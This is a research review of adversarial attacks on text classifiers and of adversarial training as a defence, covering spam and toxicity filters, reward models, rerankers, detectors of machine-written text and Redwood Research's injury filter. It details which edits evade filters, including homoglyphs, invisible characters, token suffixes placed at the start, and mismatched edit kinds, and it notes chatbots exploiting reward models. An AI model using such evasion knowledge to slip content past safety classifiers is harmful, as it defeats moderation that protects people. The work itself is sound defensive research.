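The large drops for particle swarm search also call for some caution. In an earlier comparison by Yoo and colleagues, it was the strongest search method on Yelp, using nearly 29,000 queries per success. Here it did worse on Yelp than TextFooler and PWWS, even against the ordinary classifier. It may have been allowed far fewer queries, in which case the retrained classifier only had to resist it until they ran out.

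#### Saved examples and clean accuracy

Yoo and Qi also tested the retrained BERT on 1,000 saved examples from each attack, all of which had fooled the ordinary BERT. Depending on the attack, it classified 76% to 95% of them correctly on IMDb, 72% to 92% on Yelp, 32% to 66% on short reviews, and 40% to 56% on the sentence pairs.

Accuracy on saved adversarial examples can be misleading. On Yelp, the retrained classifier got 87% of the saved TextFooler examples right, but a new TextFooler attack on it succeeded slightly more often than before retraining.

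Yoo and Qi's experiment has no control trained on clean text with a new seed, but Si and colleagues ran one that gives a rough baseline. With only the seed changed, their BERT classifiers got about 76% of saved TextFooler examples right on IMDb and 45% on short reviews. Yoo and Qi's retrained classifier got 94% and 58%, so adversarial training may account for roughly 18 points on IMDb and 12 on short reviews. The two sets of saved examples aren't quite equivalent, because Si and colleagues also kept texts on which the attack had failed.

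A2T training had almost no effect on clean accuracy:

| BERT | IMDb | Short film reviews | Yelp | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.97% | 85.40% | 96.34% | 90.29% |
| A2T training | 94.49% | 85.61% | 96.68% | 90.16% |

The changes for RoBERTa were about as small. Accuracy on text from another source also usually rose a little, though in Yoo and Qi's tests, the Yelp accuracy of BERT trained on short film reviews fell from 90.60% to 88.45%.

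Ordinary data augmentation, which uses no attack, provided some of the same robustness on IMDb. Yoo and Qi trained other classifiers on about as many extra reviews made this way. Translating reviews into German and back reduced A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%, and SSMBA, which rewrites texts with a language model, reduced it to 29.5%. A2T training reduced it to 12.7%, so more varied text alone provided about a third to a half of the improvement. On short reviews, neither kind of augmentation made much difference.

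### ToxicTrap and detectors of abuse

The relevant attack on an abuse filter makes it classify toxic text as harmless. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) built one called ToxicTrap in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*. It ranks words by replacing each with a placeholder, then tries each word's 20 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, along with several character edits: insertions, deletions, swaps of adjacent letters, and homoglyphs (characters that look like the original but have a different computer code). Against a detector with several labels, such as "insult" and "threat", the attack succeeds only if the score for "benign" rises above 0.5 and the score for every toxic label falls below 0.5.

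Bespalov and colleagues attacked three detectors, retrained them on ToxicTrap's examples, and attacked them again.

| Detector | Success before | Success after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, toxic or not (DistilBERT) | 99.27% | 60.28% | 6.8% → 13.0% | 48 → 104 |
| Comments, several labels (DistilBERT) | 98.75% | 71.7% | 7.0% → 11.8% | 49 → 91 |
| Tweets, three categories (BERT) | 72.23% | 11.17% | 19.4% → 33.1% | 48 → 75 |

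The attacks succeeded less often and needed more edits and queries. The paper gives a limit of 10% on the share of words changed, but these averages suggest the limit didn't always apply. Average performance on clean text stayed about the same or improved slightly.

For the operator of a comment filter, the result in the first row is worse once it includes the toxic comments that the detector missed without any attack. Bespalov and colleagues attacked only the toxic comments that the detector had caught, which were 59.76% of the toxic comments in the test set. It had missed the other 40% or so, and under attack its false negative rate was 99.6%. Retraining raised its average recall, the average share of each category that it recognises, from 0.794 to 0.811. If the retrained detector still passed as many harmless comments as before, it missed about 37% of toxic comments without an attack and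 roughly 75% under attack.

The tweet detector improved far more, perhaps because about 83% of its training tweets were offensive or hateful, compared with 5% of the comments. A detector trained on so few harmless tweets already tends to label doubtful ones toxic, and adding more toxic examples would strengthen that tendency.

#### Attacks left out of training

Bespalov and colleagues also trained a tweet detector on five other attacks, including versions of TextFooler, PWWS and A2T that target only the "benign" label. They tested it with ToxicTrap, which they describe as "unseen". ToxicTrap succeeded 6.08% of the time, compared with 11.17% against the detector trained on ToxicTrap itself.

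The detector wasn't trained on this attack, but it was trained on attacks with the same components. The A2T version uses the same 20 neighbours from the same embeddings. Another of the five, based on an attack called TextBugger, makes all four of ToxicTrap's character edits, and PWWS also ranks words with a placeholder. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that an unseen attack may share patterns with the ones used in training. The result is good evidence that training on a mixture of attacks protects against a new combination of the same edits, but not that it protects against a new kind of edit.

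It is also unclear how much of the low success rate reflects a better detector. Average recall on clean tweets fell from 0.710 to 0.641, while the area under the curve, which measures how well the scores rank texts at any threshold, hardly changed (0.935 to 0.932). We would expect this if the detector's scores had shifted towards some categories but it could still tell them apart almost as well. All the adversarial examples in training were toxic, so the shift may well have been towards calling tweets toxic. Zhu and colleagues saw toxicity classifiers flag far more edited harmless text after similar training. Bespalov and colleagues don't report how many harmless tweets their detectors flagged, with or without edits, so we can't tell how much of the gain an operator could have got by lowering the threshold.

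The experiment weakens one explanation for why adversarial training failed for Alzantot and colleagues, which is that they generated their examples only once. The published procedure for training on several attacks also generates all its examples before adversarial training starts and never renews them. A single batch can therefore coincide with a large drop in the success of a fresh attack, at least if the batch is big and varied and the drop isn't mostly a shift in the scores.

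### Newer results on toxic comments and text messages

More recent work shows that the effect on clean text can be larger. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) added one adversarial example for every three clean texts in a set of comments, which lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. The test set had the natural mix of toxic and harmless comments. If most were harmless, as is usual, losses of this size probably include many new false positives.

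The same paper gives another reason to distrust saved examples. The ordinary BERT detector got 0% of the adversarial test examples right, which suggests that the set contained only texts that had fooled it. Switching off two of its attention heads, small components that combine information from different words, raised its accuracy on these examples to 66% and lowered its accuracy on clean text by only 0.17 points. The detector wasn't retrained, so it can't have learned anything about the edits. A detector trained with embedding noise got 42.74% of the examples right.

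Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested similar and dissimilar edits separately. They trained a BERT spam filter on text messages, then retrained it after adding edited copies of a tenth of the spam in the training set. One version trained on only two kinds of edit: random inserted letters and invisible characters. Another trained on the full range. The test used saved edits of 300 spam messages that neither the original filter nor the version trained on two edits had seen in training. These are the shares of edited spam that each filter caught:

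| Edit in the test | Ordinary training | Trained on two edits | Trained on the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Words replaced by neighbours | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over almost perfectly to edits of the same class. The table supports this only weakly, because the ordinary filter already caught at least 94% of the messages with spaces, misspellings or replaced words, which left little room for improvement. Two points is only six messages out of 300. Homoglyphs were the one serious weakness. Training on inserted letters and invisible characters removed about two thirds of this weakness, which is considerable transfer, but the filter still missed one message in five until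 its training included homoglyphs.

After adversarial training on the full range, this filter wrongly flagged 41 of 5,000 harmless messages (0.82%), up from 15 (0.30%). Salman and colleagues call the increase marginal, but if 5% of incoming messages were spam, about one in seven flagged messages would be harmless, compared with one in 18 before.

### Learning the attack's habits

Each attack takes its words from a particular source, stops after a certain number of changes and tends to produce certain kinds of awkward phrase. A classifier can reduce its training loss by learning to handle these patterns, even if it learns little about which words mean the same thing. A classifier that had learned the meanings should resist a good synonym regardless of which attack produced it.

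Yoo and Qi's second version of A2T provides a partial test of whether classifiers learn the kinds of substitutes an attack uses. It takes its substitutes from a masked language model, as BAE does, instead of the counter-fitted embeddings that TextFooler uses. Training with this version protected better against BAE than training with the original A2T in seven of eight comparisons across BERT and RoBERTa. For BERT on the sentence pairs, it reduced BAE's success rate from 76.7% to 60.9%, while the original left it at 75.9%. These results are consistent with such learning, but against TextFooler each version did better in four of the eight comparisons, so the source of the substitutes doesn't fully explain the differences.

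Learning to resist BAE isn't necessarily an improvement, because its edits often change the correct label. Training on masked-model substitutes lowered clean accuracy in all eight cases, by as much as three points. Yoo and Qi also found that RoBERTa looked more vulnerable than BERT to this attack, although RoBERTa is usually the better model. They suspect that RoBERTa more often gave the correct label to texts whose meaning had changed, and that those answers were counted as errors.

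The best evidence that adversarial training teaches a classifier about meaning comes from IMDb. Training BERT on A2T reduced the success rate of PWWS from 87.5% to 70.9%, even though PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a different source from A2T's. But part of the drop could have other explanations. The two sources probably share many synonyms, and a classifier that had only become less sensitive to the rare word pairs that Lu and colleagues counted would resist several attacks without having learned any new synonyms.

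Yoo and Qi found that A2T training brought the network's internal representations of original and edited texts closer together for all six attacks they checked. They take this as a sign of greater robustness, but they measured it on saved examples that had fooled the ordinary classifier. The representations could also be closer because the network reacts less to any change of word, rather than because it recognises synonyms. In tests by Chen and colleagues, however, the success of antonym attacks changed little in most cases after A2T training and fell in one, so there is no strong sign that A2T made classifiers ignore words in general.

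The experiments are best explained by a classifier that mostly learns patterns specific to the attacks used in training, but also gains some general robustness where the text contains enough other evidence for the correct label. If so, training on varied edits helps more than training on many examples of one attack. The results for the tweet detector trained on five attacks also support this, though its scores may have shifted. Similarly, Tamber and colleagues found that for models that rank search results and score chatbots' replies, combining several kinds of adversarial training could give more protection against an attack than training on that attack alone.

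## Results against stronger attackers and unfamiliar attacks

A spammer whose synonym swaps no longer work can search for longer, add text instead of changing it, or put the added text in a different part of the message. Howe and colleagues tested how classifiers trained against a single attack perform in each case.

### Classifiers trained against added tokens

Howe and colleagues turned two families of language models into classifiers. The Pythia models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters and the Qwen2.5 models between 0.5 and 14 billion, although the largest Qwen2.5 model to go through adversarial training had 7 billion. There were six classification tasks, of which the Qwen2.5 models did only the first four:

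- deciding whether an email is spam
- deciding whether an IMDb review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations with a chatbot
- choosing the more harmless of two such conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- checking which of two words is longer

All three attacks add tokens to the end of a text and leave the rest unchanged. The simplest one tries sets of ten random tokens until one works. GCG uses the gradient to improve its ten tokens step by step. BEAST needs no gradient and builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time. At each step it extends the seven best versions in seven ways each, with tokens drawn from a small language model, and keeps the best seven of the 49 results.

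Adding text is less likely to change the correct label than swapping words. In the last two tasks, added text can't change the label, because the classifier's instructions are to ignore anything after the second password or word. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand.

Before adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack. On IMDb, GCG succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

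Adversarial training helped much more consistently. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The attack ran for 128 search steps in tests of the early rounds but never more than 64 in training, so the classifiers were resisting a stronger version of the attack than they had trained on. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

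Five rounds produce 1,000 adversarial examples, the same number that made no difference to Alzantot and colleagues' recurrent network. The results may differ because each round here attacks the current classifier, or because the edits are much more uniform. The ten odd tokens always come at the end of the text, whereas a synonym can appear anywhere, so a classifier can resist the added tokens by giving less weight to the end. If the classifiers did learn this, moving the added text should weaken the defence.

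### When the attack changes

Howe and colleagues varied the strength, method and position of the attack.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end | GCG at the end, with twice as many steps | Models of all sizes stayed robust |
| GCG at the end | BEAST at the end | Models of all sizes became more robust, and kept improving with more training |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG at the end | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and less for large ones |
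| GCG at the end | GCG inserted 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | No model became reliably robust |

Training on GCG protected well against BEAST, but BEAST was the weaker attack, and Howe and colleagues had chosen settings that made it faster and even weaker. Training on random tokens protected poorly against GCG. Similarly, in the HotFlip experiment on news items, training on random character changes gave almost no protection against changes chosen with the gradient.

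The results for position are consistent with the classifiers having partly learned to discount the end of the message. Large models must have learned something more general too, since they kept most of their robustness when the attack's position changed slightly. Task difficulty also mattered. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters stayed robust to this change when classifying spam, but not when choosing the more harmless conversation.

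The result for text added at the start is the least certain, because Howe and colleagues ran that test with only one random seed. The test takes far more computation than the others. These models process text from left to right and can reuse their calculations for everything before an edit, so an edit at the start leaves almost nothing to reuse. Still, a spammer can put text anywhere, so a developer who trains on added text would be wise to vary its position.

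### What more computing buys each side

Howe and colleagues also compared the computation that goes into adversarial training with the computation an attacker then needs, per message, to succeed 2% of the time. On logarithmic axes, the trend for each model is roughly a straight line, which corresponds to:

$$A = c\,D^{\,s}$$

Here $D$ is the defender's computation, $A$ is the attacker's, $c$ is a constant for each model and $s$ is the slope of the line. If $s$ were 1, doubling $D$ would force the attacker to double $A$. For every model size studied, $s$ was less than 1, so the attack succeeds more often when both sides double their computation.

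Suppose $s$ is 0.5. A defender who doubles $D$ raises the attacker's cost by a factor of only 1.41, so an attacker who has also doubled their computation has 1.41 times as much as they need. To see what the surplus is worth, one can use the relation that Howe and colleagues fitted between an attack's computation $\kappa$ and its success rate $\rho$:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the attack. If $a$ is 1, the odds of success grow in proportion to the computation, and the surplus raises the success rate from 2% to 2.8%. After both sides double their computation ten times, the attacker has 32 times as much as they need to maintain the 2% rate and succeeds about 40% of the time. The values of $s$ and $a$ are invented, but any slope below 1 would also favor the attacker.

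Howe and colleagues see some hope in larger models, whose lines were higher on the chart, meaning that an attacker needed more computation for the same $D$. They say that if this trend continues, a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend, but some of their other results count against this. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attack or its position was new, and larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation to reach the same robustness.

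It also matters that $D$ covers training the whole classifier once, while $A$ covers attacking one message. When a filter checks millions of messages, the effort of training it is spread over all of them. Spammers can spread their effort this way only if they find an addition that works on many messages.

### Models that score text

Tamber and colleagues compared a wider range of attacks on three kinds of model that score text. A retriever searches a large collection for passages relevant to a query, a reranker puts the best matches in order, and a reward model rates chatbots' replies, usually to help train a chatbot.

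Retrievers, rerankers and reward models compare texts with one another, while a classifier compares each score with a threshold. An attack on a retriever or reranker succeeds if an irrelevant passage rises to first place, and an attack on a reward model succeeds if a reply that people rejected outscores the one they chose. The difficulty depends on the scores of the competing texts. A passage raised to 0.6 wins if its best rival has 0.5 and loses if its best rival has 0.9. The success rates of these attacks therefore can't be converted into a filter's false negative rate.

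The check on labels is also different, because an irrelevant passage can lose its original meaning and remain irrelevant. Tamber and colleagues therefore let the attacks make up to 512 rounds of edits. But the edits may also make a passage relevant. In one example, the query was whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the attack started from a passage about trees. After 128 word swaps, the passage ended with claims that coffee puts people in a coma. It was nonsense, but it was no longer only about trees, so some of these successes are doubtful.

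In training, the program makes one small edit to each text and adds a penalty if the edited version $x'$ scores higher than the original $x$:

$$w \cdot \max\bigl(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\bigr)^2$$

$s$ is now the model's score, and $w$ sets the strength of the training. With $w = 2$, an edit that raises the score from 0.4 to 0.6 adds a penalty of 0.08, and an edit that lowers the score adds no penalty.

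These are the attack success rates against rerankers after medium-strength training. Brackets show the average number of steps per attack, counting each failure as 512 steps.

| Training | Simple character and word edits | HotFlip token swaps | Swaps from a masked language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% |
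| HotFlip | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% |
| Embedding noise | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.2% |
| All four | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.3% |

Training on simple edits or HotFlip slowed all three kinds of word and character attack, and the HotFlip attack needed nearly three times as many steps. Neither method helped against sentence insertion, which in this test meant adding an unrelated sentence that raised a relevant passage's score. Training on inserted text almost eliminated this weakness but made the reranker slightly easier to attack with edits.

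Combined training was the only method that lowered all four attack success rates, and it also slightly improved the reranker's ordering of unedited passages. It didn't beat the specialised methods on everything; for example, the reranker trained only on HotFlip resisted HotFlip better.

Reward models gained more from the combination. HotFlip succeeded against 95.3% of replies after ordinary training, 68.3% after HotFlip training and 64.7% after combined training. However, this comparison holds only for medium strength. When Tamber and colleagues increased the weight on HotFlip training alone, HotFlip's success rate fell to 42.0%, with no clear loss on ordinary replies. Developers would need to tune the strength of each method before concluding that a mixture is better.

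A chatbot trained with a reward model is also an unusually persistent attacker, because it keeps adjusting its replies to raise its score and may find replies that score well without being good. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with 8 billion parameters using either an ordinary reward model or one with combined adversarial training. The chatbot trained with the latter had a modest advantage under the stricter of two limits on how far a chatbot could drift from its starting point. A separate language model preferred its replies 46.1% of the time and the other chatbot's 39.9%, with the rest tied.

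Size alone again did not reliably protect models. Three reward models from another developer were tested, none with any known adversarial training. Simple edits succeeded against 86.0% of replies for the 1-billion-parameter model, 57.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 84.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Small budgets and false confidence

Most of the success rates in the reranker table are still above 90% despite adversarial training, which Tamber and colleagues attribute to the large attack budget. To show how a smaller budget changes the results, they trained a retriever strongly on simple edits, then attacked it with simple edits under two budgets.

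| | Up to 8,192 versions tried | Up to 131,072 versions tried |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Trained on simple edits | 9.28% | 78.01% |

With the smaller budget, training appears to prevent 87% of successful attacks. With the larger budget, which allows 16 times as many versions, it prevents only 22%. Both results are correct for their budgets, but reporting only the first would suggest that the problem was nearly solved. Training still made the attacker work harder at the larger budget, raising the average number of steps from 63 to 263.

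The same caution applies to Howe and colleagues' figures below 5%. A classifier that resists 128 steps of GCG may not resist several thousand, and their fitted curves imply that attack success will keep rising as attackers use more computation.

### Toxicity detectors trained on one kind of edit

People who want to get an insult past a filter can also switch to a kind of edit that the developer didn't include. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, studied nine kinds, using comments from a large public dataset:

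- **Changes to characters:** inserting symbols ("i#dio!t"), repeating letters ("iiiddiott"), swapping letters, removing letters, and homoglyphs ("id10t").
- **Changes to words:** masking letters with symbols ("id\*\*t") and replacing phrases with abbreviations.
- **Added text:** putting random harmless words in front of the comment, or an introduction in which the writer poses as an expert.

They trained a separate BERT detector on each of the nine kinds of edit and tested it on all nine. The detectors did well on the kind they had trained on and much worse on nearly all the others, often no better than chance. *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024), the earlier paper that introduced the dataset, gives accuracies for the same kind of test. This table shows six of the nine edits.

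| Trained on | Inserted symbols | Repeated letters | Swapped letters | Removed letters | Homoglyphs | Words in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols | 81.2% | 74.1% | 60.5% | 61.7% | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Repeated letters | 50.0% | 83.9% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Swapped letters | 52.0% | 51.1% | 85.8% | 80.0% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Removed letters | 79.5% | 60.2% | 80.8% | 84.9% | 72.0% | 50.1% |
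| Homoglyphs | 53.7% | 68.5% | 63.9% | 67.5% | 81.0% | 50.0% |
| Words in front | 50.8% | 58.4% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 51.1% | 90.8% |
| All nine kinds | 85.4% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 81.8% | 91.1% |

Half of the test comments were toxic, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The detector trained on repeated letters scored exactly 50.00% on five of the eight other kinds of attack, which suggests that it gave every comment the same label. If so, its accuracy doesn't show whether it let every toxic comment through or blocked every harmless one.

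Training on removed letters helped a great deal against inserted symbols, but the reverse helped much less. None of the detectors trained on character edits could handle comments with harmless words added in front. Howe and colleagues' classifiers also failed when added text moved to the start, although their training had included text added elsewhere.

The detector trained on all nine kinds of attack beat the specialised detectors on eight of them, so learning several kinds at once did no overall harm. However, it also had nine times as much training data.

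These experiments probably exaggerate how badly an ordinary filter would transfer. Each specialised detector was trained on only 2,584 comments, all with the same kind of edit. Salman and colleagues trained their spam filter on thousands of ordinary messages as well as messages with two kinds of edit, and it caught most spam with unfamiliar homoglyphs. The toxicity dataset is also unusually hard because it keeps only edited comments that had fooled a detector, though it does include harmless comments with the same edits as the toxic ones.

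Kang and colleagues built ContiGuard for developers who discover new kinds of edit one at a time. For each comment, a large language model generates possible meanings of the disguised text and identifies parts that may be toxic. The detector uses this output along with the comment. When a new kind of edit appears, the detector trains on examples of it and a few saved examples of earlier ones, so that it can still detect the earlier kinds.

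After training on all nine kinds of edit, ContiGuard averaged 86.5%, compared with 78.3% for a detector trained on each kind in turn and 85.9% for one trained on all of them together. Without the language model's notes, ContiGuard fell to 82.0%, so the notes account for more than half of its advantage over plain training in turn. The method still needs labelled examples of each new edit, so someone has to notice the edit first.

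### A shared task on machine-written text

In the experiments so far, the same people usually chose both the attacks and the defence, but in a shared task the organisers set the test and other teams build systems for it. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a shared task on detecting machine-written text. The machine-written documents came from 11 language models, all from before 2025, and covered eight types of text, such as news, poetry and recipes. The organisers disguised these documents with 11 kinds of edit and gave every team the code for the edits.

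The organisers measured the share of machine-written documents that a detector caught when its threshold wrongly flagged 5% of human-written ones. They set a separate threshold for each detector and type of text. The average of 49.2% for homoglyphs means detectors missed just over half of those documents. The averages cover 26 detectors, including four that the organisers supplied for comparison. The last two columns show the two joint winners.

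| Edit | Average of all detectors | Leidos | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 69% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Homoglyphs | 49.2% | 97.3% | 91.9% |
| Paraphrase | 60.6% | 92.3% | 91.6% |
| Synonyms | 61.3% | 98.6% | 96.2% |
| Misspellings | 66.8% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Invisible spaces | 67.9% | 92.7% | 99.3% |

Homoglyphs, paraphrase and synonyms were the three hardest edits on average. Dugan and colleagues conclude that paraphrases and synonyms remain difficult even for teams that have the attack code, but the individual results suggest otherwise for synonyms, which lowered the two winners' scores by only 0.7 and 3.1 points. The low average for synonyms comes partly from detectors that had no training on the task and instead measure how predictable a text is to a language model. A synonym makes the text less predictable and therefore more human-looking, and one such detector's score fell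 from 74.5% to 22.7%. Paraphrase lowered the scores of trained detectors more than synonyms did, including one that fell from 91.8% to 57.7%.

The winners scored an impressive 97.7% overall across the edits, but on a fixed set of documents. Nobody searched for synonyms that would fool a particular detector, as TextFooler or A2T would, so the score is weak evidence of how well the winners would handle a new attack.

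Some of the high scores may also come from shortcuts. Dugan and colleagues describe applying the edits only to machine-written documents, in which case an invisible space would mark a document as machine-written. One of the comparison detectors caught 55.7% of unedited documents but 99.9% of those with invisible spaces. The unedited documents also contained clues, such as numbered steps that appeared only in the machine-written recipes. When the organisers removed the most obvious of these clues and retrained a detector, its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67.

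### Cleaning the input

Several teams used fixed rules to undo possible edits in each document before classifying it. A program can delete invisible characters, reduce several spaces to one, and replace each homoglyph with the ordinary letter it resembles. If the rules restore the original text exactly, the classifier gives its original answer and needs no adversarial training against that edit.

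This happened in the shared task. Pangram, which cleaned every document, caught 99.3% of unedited documents and the same share of those with invisible spaces, extra spaces, extra paragraph breaks or changed capitals. Another team's much weaker detector caught 46.7% of unedited documents and the same share with each of these four edits. Such exact matches would be unlikely unless cleaning had removed the edits almost completely.

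Homoglyphs are harder to remove in practice, although the principle is the same. A table can map the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a", because a reader sees the same letter and only one English spelling makes sense. But the table must include every look-alike an attacker might use, and Kang and colleagues collected about 2,700 for their toxicity dataset. Pangram caught 91.9% of documents with homoglyphs and the weaker detector only 20.8%, so both teams' rules probably missed some. The rules also need exceptions, because turning every "0" into "o" repairs "idi0t" but damages "100", and Cyrillic letters in Russian text should stay as they are.

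Developers can deal with homoglyphs in ways other than cleaning the text. Leidos did better than Pangram on homoglyphs, and the organisers mention no cleaning in their description of Leidos's system. Training on homoglyphs also worked for Salman and colleagues' spam filter. A developer can combine cleaning with training on homoglyphs, as long as the training text goes through the same cleaning as incoming messages.

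A similar rule, deleting all vowel marks, might help with Arabic. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, found that adding vowel marks cut the accuracy of some sentiment classifiers by 92%. Adversarial training improved robustness overall, but character changes remained a problem. The original tweets contained no vowel marks, so deleting the marks would have restored the text exactly. If a writer used vowel marks deliberately, the same rule could remove useful information, since the marks can distinguish words with the same letters.

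No comparable rule can undo a synonym swap. When a program finds "brainy" in a review, it can't determine whether the writer chose that word or an attacker substituted it for "brilliant". Replacing every group of synonyms with one standard word would remove the attacker's choice, but also meaningful differences, such as that between "funny" and "laughable". A detector of machine-written text would lose even more, because word choice is much of its evidence. Paraphrase also changes the order and structure of sentences, so many originals could have led to the same edited text. To catch these edits, the classifier has to be trained to recognise the meaning or style in its new form.

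Filters can instead reject text to which a language model assigns low probability, which should catch strings of odd tokens. Howe and colleagues tested this on 21 texts attacked with BEAST, scoring each stretch of ten tokens by how improbable it was. The attack raised the highest score in only two texts. Scores also varied so much between texts that any fixed limit would have missed many attacks or blocked many ordinary messages.

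## A filter tested for very rare misses

Most of the classifiers described so far still missed a large share of edited texts after retraining. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to build a filter that would never miss. Its researchers wanted to learn how to prevent failures too serious to happen even once, and they used injuries to characters in stories as a harmless stand-in for those failures.

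### The task and the labels

In Ziegler and colleagues' system, a language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A classifier then estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury. If the estimate is above the threshold, the program discards the sentence and the language model writes another, up to 100 times. The classifier is a version of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, with 304 million parameters.

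A sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, a living person or animal suffered a new injury, or an earlier injury turned out to be worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted too. No program can check this, so people labelled every text. When they were unsure, the text went into the training set as injurious.

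The stories came from a large archive of fan fiction. Injuries are rare even there, so the researchers used simple rules to pick out likely passages. One rule selected passages with "sliced" near a word for a weapon and no word for food nearby. The resulting training set had 166,210 snippets (three sentences of story plus the new one), of which 10% were injurious. The researchers repeated the injurious snippets up to five times during training to balance the two classes better.

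### Three sources of adversarial examples

The first adversarial examples came from contractors, who wrote snippets from scratch on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they believed it described an injury. Partway through, the researchers retrained the classifier on the examples collected so far, hoping the contractors would then find new weaknesses.

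Next, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets. The researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted, collecting five to ten for each original. In the third round, contractors started from injurious snippets and used a tool to rewrite them until the classifier's score fell below 5%. Other people then labelled the results.

| Source | Training snippets | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
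| Ordinary stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by contractors | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

By these percentages, only about 6,350 of the 18,910 added snippets were valid adversarial examples. Labellers saw no definite injury in the rest, so the classifier's low score was usually right. Ziegler and colleagues trained on all the snippets with their human labels, so the training data also included harmless examples of edited text. But a tool-assisted rewrite was six times as likely to be injurious as an ordinary snippet, so signs of rewriting were still a useful clue to injury.

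### Word substitution with a person in charge

The rewriting tool used much the same parts as an automated synonym attack. It highlighted the words whose embeddings had the largest gradients, which are also the words A2T tries to replace first. When a contractor clicked on a word, a masked language model suggested replacements, as in BAE and BERT-ATTACK. The tool sorted these by how much each would lower the classifier's score. Contractors could also insert words or type freely.

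An automated attack decides whether an edit is acceptable by checking part of speech and sentence similarity, but neither check can establish that someone in the story is still hurt. A contractor can judge this directly, so they can make changes that no synonym attack would allow. In one session, a researcher started with a character who takes out his binoculars and talks of searching "over a hundred bodies". Eight minutes later, the character was looking through the scope of a rifle, the bodies were "lifeless", and the score had fallen from 67% to 27%. "Rifle" is not a synonym for "binoculars", but the people in the story are still dead after the swap.

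Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the team had tried several automated attacks from the literature. Many weren't very good, and people still had to check whether the altered text described an injury. A model that could check this reliably would have made a better filter than the one under attack.

People are slow, though, and they still produce invalid examples. Even contractors who were trying to keep the injury ended up with text that other readers often didn't label injurious. This was partly because they were told to push the score as low as possible, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury less clear.

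### A threshold of 0.2%

For the final comparison, Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers. The baseline used ordinary stories only, and each of the others added one more source of adversarial examples. The researchers removed an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so all four classifiers trained on 166,210 snippets. For each classifier, they tried 25 combinations of random seed and learning rate and kept the best. All four also trained with slight perturbations of the input, a technique related to the embedding noise described earlier.

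The thresholds were extremely low. The filters rejected any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, or one in 500.

| Training | Threshold | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
| With contractors' snippets | 0.208% | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases too | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites too | 0.18% | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

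To choose a threshold, the researchers asked contractors to compare pairs of sentences from the language model, and used their answers to estimate how filtering would affect quality. They picked the lowest threshold at which they were confident people would prefer the filtered sentence at least 48% of the time (50% would mean no loss in quality). In a direct check on 5,000 prompts, people preferred the filtered sentence 49.2% to 49.6% of the time across the four filters.

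The last filter rejected about 23,900 harmless test snippets and caught 2,445 injurious ones, or nearly ten false alarms for each correct rejection. A story generator can tolerate this because it can always write another sentence that continues the story equally well, but a website can't replace a harmless comment that its filter removes. An abuse filter with a false positive rate of 25% would be useless, so the very low miss rates here don't carry over to ordinary moderation.

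### Two misses on ordinary text

The test on ordinary text used 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. At least two people labelled each snippet. Every filter missed two or three injurious snippets, so retraining made no measurable difference.

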